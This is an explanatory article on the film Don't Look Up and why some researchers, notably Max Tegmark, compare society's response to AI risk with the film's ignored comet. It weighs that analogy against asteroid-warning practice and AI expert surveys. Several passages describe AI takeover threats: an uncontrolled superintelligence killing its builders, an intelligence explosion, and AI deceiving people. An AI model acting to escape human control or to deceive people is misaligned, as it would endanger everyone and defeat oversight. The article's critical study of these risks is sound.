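# AI risk and the film Don't Look Up: why researchers compare them, and whether the comparison holds

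## The film and what it was about

*Don't Look Up* is a 2021 American satirical film that Adam McKay wrote and directed, based on a story he created with the journalist David Sirota. Two astronomers discover a comet that will wipe out life on Earth in about six months, and they fail to get the government, the press or the public to act on the warning. Netflix released the film worldwide on 24 December 2021, and it became one of the most watched in the company's history. McKay meant the comet to represent climate change, but others have since applied it to other dangers. Some AI researchers, including the physicist Max Tegmark, say society is responding to the danger from advanced AI much as the people in the film respond to the comet.

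Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend. The researchers who compare AI risk to the film mainly fear a superintelligence that nobody has managed to align. They class this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and large comets can also be existential risks.

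### The plot and its figures

Kate Dibiasky (Jennifer Lawrence), a doctoral student at Michigan State University, discovers a comet. Her supervisor, Randall Mindy (Leonardo DiCaprio), works out its orbit, and the predicted distance between the comet and the Earth keeps shrinking until he sees that the two will collide. *It's the Ultimate Disaster Scenario, but How Likely Is It?* (Sherman, 2021), published on Netflix's own website, reports that Dante Lauretta, a planetary scientist who led a NASA mission to the asteroid Bennu, found the scene's terms and method credible. However, Mindy becomes nearly certain much faster than astronomers usually can. Lauretta explained that they usually cannot tell at discovery whether an object will hit, because they have watched it cross only a short stretch of sky, and that the estimate tightens over weeks or years of further observation.

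Mindy reports a 99.78 percent chance of impact, according to Yarlagadda, who interviewed the film's science adviser, the astronomer Amy Mainzer, for *Netflix's most realistic apocalypse movie reveals a controversial scientific debate*. Physics World gives 99.87 percent, which looks like the same number with two digits swapped. Sherman gives the warning time as six months and 14 days, while Yarlagadda quotes Dibiasky counting down from six months and ten days; both can be right if she is speaking four days after the discovery. The comet's size is harder to settle. Mindy says on television that it is six to nine kilometres across, but Dibiasky calls it twice the size of the object behind the Chicxulub impact, which killed off the dinosaurs. Lauretta put that object at roughly ten kilometres. A comet of any of these sizes would cause a mass extinction.

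The astronomers take their result to the White House with Teddy Oglethorpe, the head of NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office. President Janie Orlean (Meryl Streep) asks what it will cost her and complains about the timing, with midterm elections approaching. Oglethorpe tells her that NASA has plans for such an object, but she decides to "sit tight and assess" until after the vote. She seizes on the missing fraction of a percent, which the media later use to dismiss the two astronomers as cranks. Mainzer told Yarlagadda that the scene mattered to her because scientists use "uncertainty" to describe how precisely something has been measured, while the public tends to hear an admission of ignorance.

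Dibiasky and Mindy then leak the news on a breakfast television show. The hosts usually keep bad news light, and one asks whether the comet could be made to land on his ex-wife's house in New Jersey. Dibiasky loses her temper on air. The public barely reacts, and the director of NASA, a donor to Orlean with no background in astronomy, plays down the danger.

Orlean acts only when she needs a distraction from a scandal over her Supreme Court nominee. She orders a mission to knock the comet off course with nuclear explosives, but calls it back after a successful launch. Peter Isherwell (Mark Rylance), head of the technology company BASH and another of her large donors, has discovered that the comet contains minerals used in phones and computers. According to Harper (2021), in *If You Think "Don't Look Up" Is Just an Allegory About Climate*, a Slate essay reprinted by Mother Jones, Isherwell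 values them at $32 trillion. The screenwriting site Save the Cat! and the fan encyclopedia TV Tropes both give $140 trillion. Harper's figure probably deserves more trust because he presents it as a quotation from the film. Lauretta doubted the premise of a mineral-rich comet, since comets are mostly ice.

Isherwell proposes to break the comet into manageable pieces and collect them, using technology that no independent scientist has reviewed. Harper thinks this character is the cleverest thing in the script because he is sincere. Isherwell believes the comet's metals will end poverty, and he takes offence when somebody calls him a businessman.

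The public now splits into people who fear the comet, people who want the jobs that mining it would bring, and people who deny that it exists. Mindy works for the administration and promotes the mining plan, but later breaks with the administration. Once the comet is visible to the naked eye, he and Dibiasky start a campaign with the slogan "Just Look Up", and Orlean answers with "Don't Look Up". Russia, India and China prepare their own deflection mission, but it explodes on take-off. BASH's attempt to break up the comet also fails. Orlean, Isherwell and other members of the elite leave on a spaceship, and the comet strikes off the coast of Chile.

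Specialists disagree about whether the recalled mission could have worked in reality. Lauretta told Sherman that no space agency has anything ready to launch against such an object, and that blowing it up would only turn a cannonball into shotgun pellets. *Don't Forget To Look Up* (2022), a technical paper prompted by the film, reaches a more hopeful result for a comet ten kilometres across found six months before impact. In its plan, an array of nuclear devices leaves Earth five months before impact, meets the comet one month before impact, and breaks it into fragments that drift apart at five metres per second. A fragment moving sideways at that speed would travel about 13,000 kilometres in a month, twice the Earth's radius, and so would miss. But a launch one month after discovery is possible only if the hardware already exists, and the paper's conclusion explicitly requires advance preparation.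 In the film, Orlean's government already has what it needs, which makes its choice much simpler than a real one would be.

### What McKay and Sirota meant by it

McKay has told the story of the film's origin several times, with small variations. Around 2018 he read a United Nations climate report and David Wallace-Wells's book *The Uninhabitable Earth*, and he stopped thinking of climate change as a problem for his grandchildren. He tried out several ideas for thrillers and dystopias but worried that each would reach only people who already agreed with him. Sirota, a former speechwriter for Bernie Sanders, complained to him about how little the news covered climate change. McKay recalled in an interview with The New Republic that Sirota said it was as though an asteroid were about to destroy all life and nobody cared. McKay liked the idea because it let him make a comedy for a wide audience.

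Parts of the plot correspond to McKay's view of climate politics. The New Republic's interviewer asked him whether Isherwell's scheme referred to technology for removing carbon from the air. McKay answered that he had in mind the late 1970s, when, as he tells it, oil companies knew about the warming and seemed briefly ready to act, until the profit motive stopped them. The recalled rockets represent that moment. The journalist Nathan Robinson, who interviewed McKay about three years after the release for Current Affairs' *How 'Don't Look Up' Powerfully Exposed the Absurdity of Climate Inaction*, saw a parallel between the mining plan and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). In both cases, he thought, people come to believe in an untested fix because it spares them a costly one.

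McKay had a script by December 2019. The COVID-19 pandemic then stopped production for about six months, during which he saw scene after scene play out in the news. He told the World Economic Forum (2022) that he had always thought the film was directly about the climate, but that during the shutdown he and his actors came to think "it's about how we handle the threat." On this account, the film is about a society that can no longer pass on plain information. McKay explained this more sympathetically to the public than the film's reputation would suggest. He said that experts and elites had been wrong or dishonest about the Iraq War, opioids and the housing market, and that people who no longer trust them are not crazy, even if they should trust them on climate.

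McKay kept his original description of the film alongside this broader one. In promotional material for Netflix he referred to "giant looming threats" in the plural, but when he spoke to a group of climate journalists in 2025, he again talked about the climate and the news media's failure to treat it as an emergency. Reuters Institute's *'Don't Look Up' director calls for urgency in climate change coverage* quotes his charge that the large outlets answer to advertisers and corporate interests, and adds that the New York Times and the BBC cover climate regularly. Anyone who applies the film to another danger can therefore cite McKay's comments on its theme, but not a change in his main purpose.

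### The dispute over the comet as a picture of climate change

Many climate scientists liked the film. In a post also titled *Don't Look Up* on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, Gavin Schmidt (2022) called it a powerful metaphor for both climate change and the pandemic. He argued that its mockery of how politics treats science does not depend on the particular disaster. A less favorable piece in Avidly (2022), a channel of the Los Angeles Review of Books, argued that viewers already know that the climate is in danger and that governments should listen to scientists, so the comet mainly draws their attention away from the climate.

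Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, made the most developed objection. In *"Don't Look Up" and the cinema of existential risk* he argued that climate change and a comet are different kinds of political problem. Under climate policy, people accept costs now to prevent harms that fall largely in the future and on people in other countries. Understanding the science does not remove that conflict of interest. The comet in the film would kill everyone within months, including those who pay for the rockets, so there is no such conflict.

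No single act would fix the climate, either. Yglesias pointed out that committed environmentalists disagree about nuclear power and carbon capture, and that people in left-leaning states who accept the science still resist petrol taxes and nearby solar plants. He also did not accept that the press is the main obstacle, since major outlets have climate desks and the voters who block climate policy in America mostly distrust those outlets.

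Artificial Ocean (2022), an anonymous personal website, adds another difference between the comet and climate change, a physical one. A large comet either hits or misses, and once the last attempt to deflect it has failed, Mindy and Dibiasky can do nothing more to stop it, so they have dinner with friends. Climate damage grows with every ton of carbon dioxide, so it is never too late to prevent some of it, and a film that suggests otherwise could encourage people to give up.

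These objections seem right about the hazard itself, but they are weaker against McKay's account of the response. A leader who delays until after an election, or a donor who gets a policy reversed, would fit a story about climate as well as one about a comet. The mining plot also provides some of the conflict of interest that Yglesias found missing, because it gives powerful people a reason to want the comet to keep coming.

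Yglesias still recommended the film as one about existential risk in general. He argued that preparing for real comets is as simple as McKay's plot requires, because NASA would need a clear mandate and a bigger budget, and there are no complicated trade-offs. A commenter on the essay disagreed, estimating that interceptors able to launch on a few months' notice would probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars, for an event that happens about once in 20 million years. The commenter also thought the film got the press's behavior backwards, since journalists eagerly cover any story about a dangerous asteroid, and suggested that in a more realistic script the public would ignore a true warning after years of false ones.

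Several other writers took up the wider reading. Robert Wright, in the NonZero Newsletter, preferred it to both the climate and the COVID interpretations, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Movie Review*, called the film "primarily a movie about existential risk". The economics writer Ryan Avent agreed that a comet resembles a pandemic more than it resembles climate change, but he thought the choice of calamity hardly mattered, because the film depicts a country losing its ability to take its own upkeep seriously.

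Harper made the fullest case for reading the film as a story about existential risk. He accepted the climate interpretation but thought it was too narrow, and in December 2021 he already listed "malevolent artificial intelligence" among the dangers it obscures, along with nuclear war, supervolcanoes and pandemics. Unlike climate change, he argued, most of these get little research, publicity or money. He cited the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, using an example from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord: its annual budget was under $2 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Yglesias offered an explanation for this kind of neglect that does not require anyone to be corrupt or stupid. He argued that ordinary politics deals with things that happen all the time, while a danger that could end humanity has by definition not happened yet, so it sounds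 weird, and so does anyone who keeps talking about it.

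## The comparison with AI, and the four claims inside it

Harper's list of December 2021 included AI among several dangers. Other reviewers who worried about existential risk said the film fits AI better than climate change. They had in mind Orlean's decision to recall the rockets so that the comet's minerals could be mined. They thought a company close to building AGI would be similarly tempted to accept some risk to everyone in return for a fortune.

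The comparison reached a much larger audience in April 2023, when TIME published an essay by Max Tegmark. He does AI research at MIT and is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. A month earlier, the institute had published an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

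### Tegmark's essay

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) imagines that half of all astronomers give an asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity. One would expect people to mount a mission to deflect it. He cites a survey in which, as he reports it, half of AI researchers gave AI the same chance of causing human extinction, and he complains that the most influential responses have been denial, mockery and resignation. McKay aimed the film at the response to climate change, but Tegmark calls it "an even better parody of humanity's reaction to the rise of AI."

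He does not explain why it is better, but Yglesias's objection to the climate reading offers one reason. A superintelligence that escaped control could kill the people who built it, just as the comet would kill the people who paid for the rockets, so on this point AI resembles the comet more than climate change does.

Most of the essay is a list of thirteen replies to the warning about AI. Tegmark rewords each one as a remark about an asteroid and then answers it.

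The reply "There is no asteroid" stands for the view that machines can never match human intelligence. Tegmark answers that intelligence is information processing, whether carbon atoms in a brain or silicon atoms in a computer do it. Other people accept that AGI will come but assume that progress will then stop, or that large language models (programs like GPT-4 that learn from huge amounts of text) could not improve themselves quickly. Tegmark answers them with an argument that Irving J. Good made in the 1960s. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and people would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His argument does not require the later machines to be language models. Tegmark thinks much better designs must exist, because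 Einstein's brain ran on 12 watts and learned physics from far less data than GPT-4 did.

Good's argument is about what would follow if such a machine existed, so it does not answer people who think the machine is far off. Tegmark replies to them that experts have been shortening their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but came to think it might take 20 or less. Tegmark also cites a Microsoft paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. In *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"*, the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré objected that many experts expected AGI very late or never, and that the Microsoft paper had not been peer reviewed and read rather like marketing. Opinion has since moved in Tegmark's direction. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.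 Should they be?* (2026), people who once put the worst dangers about a decade away now put them in the next few years, and some former skeptics have partly changed their minds. However, many premises behind these forecasts are still "hotly contested".

Two of the thirteen replies are reassurances. One is that a superintelligence would be harmless, because it could have no goals or because greater intelligence brings greater kindness. Tegmark answers that humans wiped out the West African black rhino because they were smarter and had other uses for its land and horns, not because they hated it. The other reassurance is that the industry is careful. He responds that the companies had done four things that an earlier generation of thinkers would have told developers never to do with a powerful AI: teach it to write code, connect it to the internet, let outside programmers build on it, and start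 an arms race over it.

The reply closest to the film's plot is "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable". Tegmark agrees that an aligned superintelligence could be enormously valuable, and objects only that nobody will enjoy that value if superintelligence kills everyone first. To people who say a pause would let China win, he answers that six months would not decide the race, and that neither country wins if the race ends in a superintelligence nobody controls.

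Some people would rather not discuss the subject. Some of them think it distracts from the harms AI already does, while companies fear regulation and researchers fear for their funding. Tegmark also wants more attention paid to present harms, but says they will stop mattering if humanity dies out. The remaining replies accept human extinction. Some people say humanity deserves it, and Tegmark answers that misanthropes have no right to decide for everyone else. Others see machines as the next stage of cosmic life, but he says the machines might have no consciousness or compassion. Others say nobody can prevent extinction, and he answers that not trying is the surest way to fail.

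Much of the list's persuasive force comes from the rewording, because readers already know that the asteroid is coming and every reply sounds foolish before Tegmark has answered it. "It won't hit us for a long time" is absurd when astronomers have calculated the object's orbit, but it is an ordinary thing to say about a technology nobody has built. A reader who does not yet accept the danger has only Tegmark's answers to judge by, and some are much better than others. His answer to people who think machine intelligence is impossible is strong, but in 2023 his answer to people who thought it was decades away relied on a few experts changing their minds.

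### Sirota's view, and a later use in Korea

Soon after the essay appeared, Sirota interviewed Tegmark on *Lever Time*, the podcast of The Lever, the news outlet Sirota founded. Tegmark specified that the asteroid meant superintelligence, not the loss of jobs. He said that in countless interviews since the open letter, journalists had been happy to discuss jobs but had called superintelligence too speculative or too far off.

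Three years later Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast called Doom Debates and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, asked Sirota directly whether the film was coming true. In the interview, which Shapira published as *I Challenged DON'T LOOK UP's Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI* in April 2026, Sirota agreed with much of the comparison. He said he feels "inside of our movie" when he sees the Trump administration trying to deregulate AI and to stop individual states from regulating it. Shapira played him a video that cut together AI executives promising riches and Isherwell promising riches, and Sirota thought it was accurate. (The video also helps with the comet's disputed price. In a clip from the film, a character says it is worth almost $140 trillion once "the other metals" are counted, while Sirota remembers Mindy asking what $32 trillion matters if everyone dies. Both figures probably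 come from the script.)

Sirota was more hesitant about the danger itself. He finds superintelligence terrifying but said he is no technologist and does not feel qualified to judge how real the prospect is. When Shapira asked for his "P(doom)", slang for the probability that humanity is doomed, Sirota had to ask what the term meant. He said he was ultimately not "a doomer", because humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 80 years without destroying itself. Shapira later suggested that his figure must be above 10 percent, and Sirota eventually said it was "way higher". That answer was about doom in general, though it could easily be misquoted as his estimate for AI. When Shapira asked which danger would be to blame if no humans were left in 2100, Sirota said he might have picked AI a few weeks earlier but now worried more about nuclear war.

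Sirota also expects a catastrophe to come more slowly than in the film, though he does not mean decades. He compared humanity to a frog in water that is already quite warm. Shapira objected that a superintelligence could act much faster than people can react, just as humans acted too fast for other large animals, and Sirota accepted that this could happen.

Sirota has also changed how he describes the film's theme. In *Q&A* (Jefferson, 2022), an interview for Chatham House's magazine, he said the film was about people's reluctance to accept basic science and act on it. In 2026 he told Shapira that it is about whether a society can still focus on what is important. He contrasted the present with 1983, when *WarGames* came out, a film in which a computer controls the American nuclear arsenal. He said that it frightened President Reagan and that Congress soon passed laws on computer security.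 He doubts that any film could do that today. The newer description suits AI better. The danger from superintelligence is not basic science, as the warming effect of carbon dioxide is, but people can also fail to pay attention to an uncertain danger.

The comparison was still in use in late 2026, when the South Korean broadcaster SBS held a forum at which Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the keynote. Yudkowsky helped found the study of alignment and now wants all work towards superintelligence to stop. SBS's *코앞에 다가온 '죽음의 천사', 룩 업!* ("The 'angel of death' is upon us, look up!") retells the film's plot and describes the forum, in the journalist's own words, as full of warnings that AI is the comet. But the journalist also reports that many speakers were encouraged by growing concern about AI, and takes this to mean that people are at least looking up.

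### How the analogy works, and where fiction comes in

When people argue by analogy, they reason that a new case shares certain features with a known one, so it probably shares some further property too. For example, if a drug poisons mice, scientists infer that it will probably poison people, because mice and people share much of their biology. The inference works only if the shared features are relevant to the further property and no relevant difference undermines it. A difference in how mouse and human livers break down the drug would be relevant, unlike the fact that mice have tails.

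In the comparison, the comet is the known case and advanced AI is the new one. In both cases scientists give a warning, politicians think about elections, the media prefer lighter subjects and rich men expect to profit. In the film the warning is also true. The shared features don't show that the warning about AI is true too, because they all concern how people respond, and people can joke about a false warning or put it off just as easily as a true one. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten warnings of catastrophe is true, and that governments ignore 90 percent of the true ones and 95 percent of the false ones. About 9.5 percent of the ignored warnings are then true, compared with 10 percent of all warnings, so the fact that a government ignored a warning is almost no help in deciding whether to believe it.

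Tegmark avoids this mistake by arguing for the danger separately, with the survey and Good's argument, and using the film to describe the response. His imaginary asteroid is a better analogy than the film because it holds the probability fixed. If a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a great effort against an asteroid, it should also justify one against AI. This argument works only if the two figures deserve equal trust. Astronomers would get theirs by measuring an orbit, while AI researchers gave theirs as personal judgments, and a critic can fairly call that difference relevant.

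The film is also weak as a known case because its events never happened. Viewers despise Orlean for deciding to "sit tight and assess", but they know she is wrong only because McKay decided that the astronomers were right. If he had written a later scene in which other astronomers find a mistake in Mindy's calculation, her decision in the same White House scene would look like caution about an alarming claim from an academic she has never met. The film therefore cannot count as evidence that people who dismiss warnings are usually wrong.

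McKay also adjusted the danger to suit the story. *Highlights From The Comments On "Don't Look Up"*, Scott Alexander's collection of responses to his review, includes a passage from The New Yorker about how McKay and Mainzer designed the comet. He had imagined it 32 kilometres across. She told him that people give up if it is too big, and they settled on nine, which would still wipe out humanity but left some chance of stopping it. She wanted a warning time of four or five years, about as long as it would take to build the spacecraft, but McKay kept six months because a longer wait would have spoiled the drama. In the film, the first mission still takes off without trouble. John Schilling, a reader who had once given a conference talk on deflecting comets, calculated that a real mission would need at least 1,100 nuclear warheads and roughly as many launches of a Falcon Heavy, one of the most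 powerful rockets then available, if engineers took three months to build the hardware and it reached the comet a month before impact.

Tegmark told Sirota on *Lever Time* that he had expected people to take superintelligence more seriously, and that he would probably not have made this mistake if he had seen the film earlier. A film can suggest what to look for, but his evidence that people avoid the subject came from journalists who kept avoiding it with him, and he would have had it without the film.

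### Four claims that need separate evidence

In McKay's script, four things are true of the comet: it is coming, people neglect it, they neglect it for bad reasons, and the rockets could stop it. Saying that the world is treating AI like the comet therefore means making four claims about AI, any of which could be false even if the others are true. Someone who gave each claim an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all four together only a 41 percent chance, so the whole comparison is less certain than its parts. But two of the claims are enough to justify acting. If the danger is real and something can be done about it, there is reason to act, whatever the public thinks and why.

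The danger claim is that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, rejects it as a story that the AI industry has imposed. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) objects more simply that being able to imagine a disaster does not mean it will happen. That is true, but it doesn't answer people who have given reasons for expecting the disaster. If Ball is right, the public may still have dismissed the warning for bad reasons and been correct only by luck.

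The neglect claim is that the public, the media and governments respond far less than such a danger warrants. If Orlean had let the first mission continue, this claim would have been false of the comet, because the response would have been adequate even though the danger was just as real. For AI, the speakers at the SBS forum saw some movement towards an adequate response. Sirota told Shapira that he takes hope from polls in which Americans distrust AI and the big technology companies, although distrusting an industry is different from fearing extinction. If the neglect claim is false today, the explanation claim applies to little besides the slow response of earlier years.

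The explanation claim is that the response is weak because of bias, distraction and vested interest, not because the evidence is weak. This claim has the most rival explanations, several of them from people who take the warnings seriously. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) allows that the people giving the warnings may be wrong, exaggerating or right, and suggests that ordinary people stay calm because they have no power over AI policy. An observer could not tell someone who sensibly gets on with life from someone who has not noticed the danger. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) declines to judge the predictions and blames the way experts deliver them. One of his examples is Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above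 10 percent, in what Wennerberg heard as the tone of a fun fact. Another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, surrounded an even more alarming estimate with qualifications. Two posts are weak evidence for a theory about the whole public, but they show that people can ignore a true warning without being foolish or corrupt.

The evidence available to the public can also be weak even if the danger is real. In November 2026 the research group METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but Mother Jones notes that Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, saying competitors could use it. A reader unconvinced by the published version is not behaving like Orlean. Tegmark has another explanation for the companies' behavior. He told Sirota that their leaders are mostly good people who are frightened by the technology, but that none of them can stop alone because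 a competitor would overtake them. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each party gains by continuing. That explanation doesn't apply to Isherwell, because nobody else is racing him to mine the comet.

The remedy claim is that some action would remove or greatly reduce the danger if people took it in time. Tegmark says the film's scientists have a workable plan, but later admits that AI safety researchers have "failed to develop a trustworthy plan" and need more time, which he wants the pause to provide. Sirota thinks the very smart people in the field must know how to build an off switch, and he describes this as faith. Shapira considers AI a harder problem than climate change, because solar power can replace oil but nothing can replace AI. The journalist at SBS accepts most of the comparison but cannot see how rival countries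 could check that the others had stopped. If that doubt is right, people could overcome every failing that McKay satirized and still lack a workable remedy.

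## How certain the danger is, compared with a comet

In arguing for the danger claim, Tegmark treats a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI like a 10 percent chance of extinction from an asteroid. Astronomers and AI researchers estimate these chances in very different ways, as an asteroid that space agencies tracked in early 2025 illustrates.

### How astronomers warn of an asteroid

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile that searches the sky for NASA picked up a faint moving object, soon named 2024 YR4. It had passed closest to the Earth two days earlier. Software posted the sighting on a public page, and within hours several other observers had measured the object's position, including an independent astronomer in Japan using a telescope only 26 centimetres wide. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review he wrote while working for NASA, Borzych (2025) counts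 more than 500 published observations in the months that followed.

Each observation records where the object stood against the stars at a given moment. Under gravity, only certain orbits pass through all the recorded positions, but a few nights of observations still leave a wide range of possible orbits. Analysts project these orbits forward, and the impact probability is the share that would hit the Earth, weighted by how well each orbit fits the observations. Three centres calculate it independently, one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and two in Italy, one of which belongs to the European Space Agency (ESA). Their first estimates of the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit on 22 December 2032 were around 0.05 percent and differed by no more than a fifth. The observations are public, so other people can repeat the calculation. Japan's space agency did so with its own software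 and got similar, slightly lower figures.

The probability then climbed for about seven weeks. Suppose the places where the asteroid could be on that day in 2032 form a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere on it. If every place is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 percent. If new observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 percent. If the line then shrinks until it no longer reaches the Earth, the chance drops almost to zero. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, this rise and sudden fall is common. While the probability was still rising, Detlef Koschny, who chairs the space agencies' planning group for such cases, told Scientific American that he would not be worried for now.

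Agencies have agreed in advance on who must be told about such an object, and when. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and analysts, issues a warning when an object larger than about ten metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. On 27 January 2025 all three centres put 2024 YR4 above 1 percent. The next evening NASA notified its own leaders, the federal disaster agency, the State Department, the Space Force and the White House science office. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) went to the United Nations on 29 January. It put the chance of impact at 1.3 percent and said blast damage could extend up to 50 kilometres from the point of impact. It added that by April the chance could rise to a few tens of percent but would more likely fall back below 1 percent. The UN's space office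 passed the warning to all member states. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*, this was the first time it had needed to do so since the UN adopted the arrangement in 2015.

By its own threshold, the planning group should start designing missions when an object larger than 50 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting within 50 years. 2024 YR4 probably qualified, since the best estimate of its size was about 60 metres. But when the group met on 5 February, it concluded that it was too early to recommend missions. Telescopes could follow the asteroid until April or May, and planning could begin then with little time lost. President Orlean also decides to wait in the film, where she says they should "sit tight and assess", but the planning group knew when better observations would arrive and still had almost eight years before the possible impact.

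NASA's centre reported the highest impact probability, 3.1 percent, on 18 February, when the other two had 2.8 and 2.3 percent. New observations brought it below 1 percent within days, and on 24 February IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004 percent, with no significant chance of an impact in the next century. It remained possible that the asteroid would hit the Moon until March 2026, when observations from the James Webb Space Telescope ruled that out, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

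These calculations involve some judgment. In late January the three centres put the same asteroid's chance of impact at 0.5, 0.89 and 0.99 percent, although each knew what data the others were using. Analysts had to leave out observations that relied on outdated star catalogues and give less weight to those without error estimates. But the centres never disagreed by much more than a factor of two, and further observations settled the matter.

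NASA has also tested one way of deflecting an asteroid. In September 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small, harmless asteroid that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 32 minutes, and NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum change for success. In CBS News' *NASA confirms DART probe's crash into an asteroid successfully changed its course*, NASA's Lori Glaze explains that a spacecraft needs less force if it reaches the object early and far from the Earth. Dimorphos is about 160 metres across. The comet in the film is nine kilometres across and would have roughly 180,000 times the volume, so the test does not show that anyone could deflect it. But the test does give engineers a measured result to use in their calculations, and they have no similar result for a superintelligence.

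### Where the AI figures come from

Tegmark's statement that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction goes back to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17 percent) answered at least some of the questions. It asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of those who answered, 48 percent gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10 percent. The median was 5 percent, and a quarter gave 0.

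AI Impacts also put more direct questions to small subgroups. The median answer was 5 percent for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 10 percent for the chance that this would happen because people could not control future AI systems. At least half of the 162 people who answered the question about control therefore gave 10 percent or more. If Tegmark had the 48 percent in mind, he left out the assumption about machines surpassing people and turned "extremely bad" into extinction. If he meant the question about control, his wording is closer, but far fewer people answered it.

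The two medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, and extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. However, different people answered the two questions, and AI Impacts suggested that the gap was due to either chance or a known bias, the tendency to find a more specific story more believable. AI Impacts also told respondents that many questions involved substantial uncertainties and asked for their "current best guesses".

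A larger survey followed in October 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It reached researchers who had published at any of six leading venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15 percent, answered. The table compares the two surveys.

| Outcome | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" in the long run, assuming machines surpass people at every task | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
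| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from advances in AI | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The medians did not change, but the share of respondents who put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. By the end of 2023, Tegmark's "half" was true of only one of the four question wordings, the one about control, where slightly more than half still gave 10 percent or more.

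The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Five people who disagreed widely, answering 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 percent, would have the same median (5 percent) and mean (16.2 percent) as the 1,321 researchers in the table. The 5 percent in "AI researchers think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction" is therefore the middle answer, not a shared view.

Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer the survey, which had a response rate of 15 percent, but this objection is weaker than it first appears. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitations obscured the topic and that payments and reminders encouraged everyone to take part. Grace and colleagues also looked for signs of bias among those who replied and found none large enough to affect the results much.

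The effect of wording is more troubling. In the 2023 survey, researchers as a group gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when the question was about every occupation, though the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million, and were far lower when the question came with examples of unlikely events and their odds. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be harder to sway. Still, rewording the question to the three centres would not have changed the impact probability of 2024 YR4.

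Newer figures can look more alarming because they concern a smaller disaster. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. In this method, participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts estimated that if companies and governments carry on as they are, 18 of the 24 risks considered each have at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest estimate, 21.5 percent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people.

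But a catastrophe in this study meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for the same period. The range of 16.9 to 26.4 percent they give around the figure for dangerous capabilities shows how much the average might change with a different set of experts, and is not a margin of error on the danger itself. They also say that their figures summarize belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

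They cite a roughly 3 percent chance of extinction this century, which was the typical answer of AI specialists in a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament also included "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on questions about the near future, whose typical answer was about 0.4 percent. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other and ended up nearly as far apart as they had started. Nobody knows whether the specialists' greater knowledge of AI matters more here than the superforecasters' better record on other questions.

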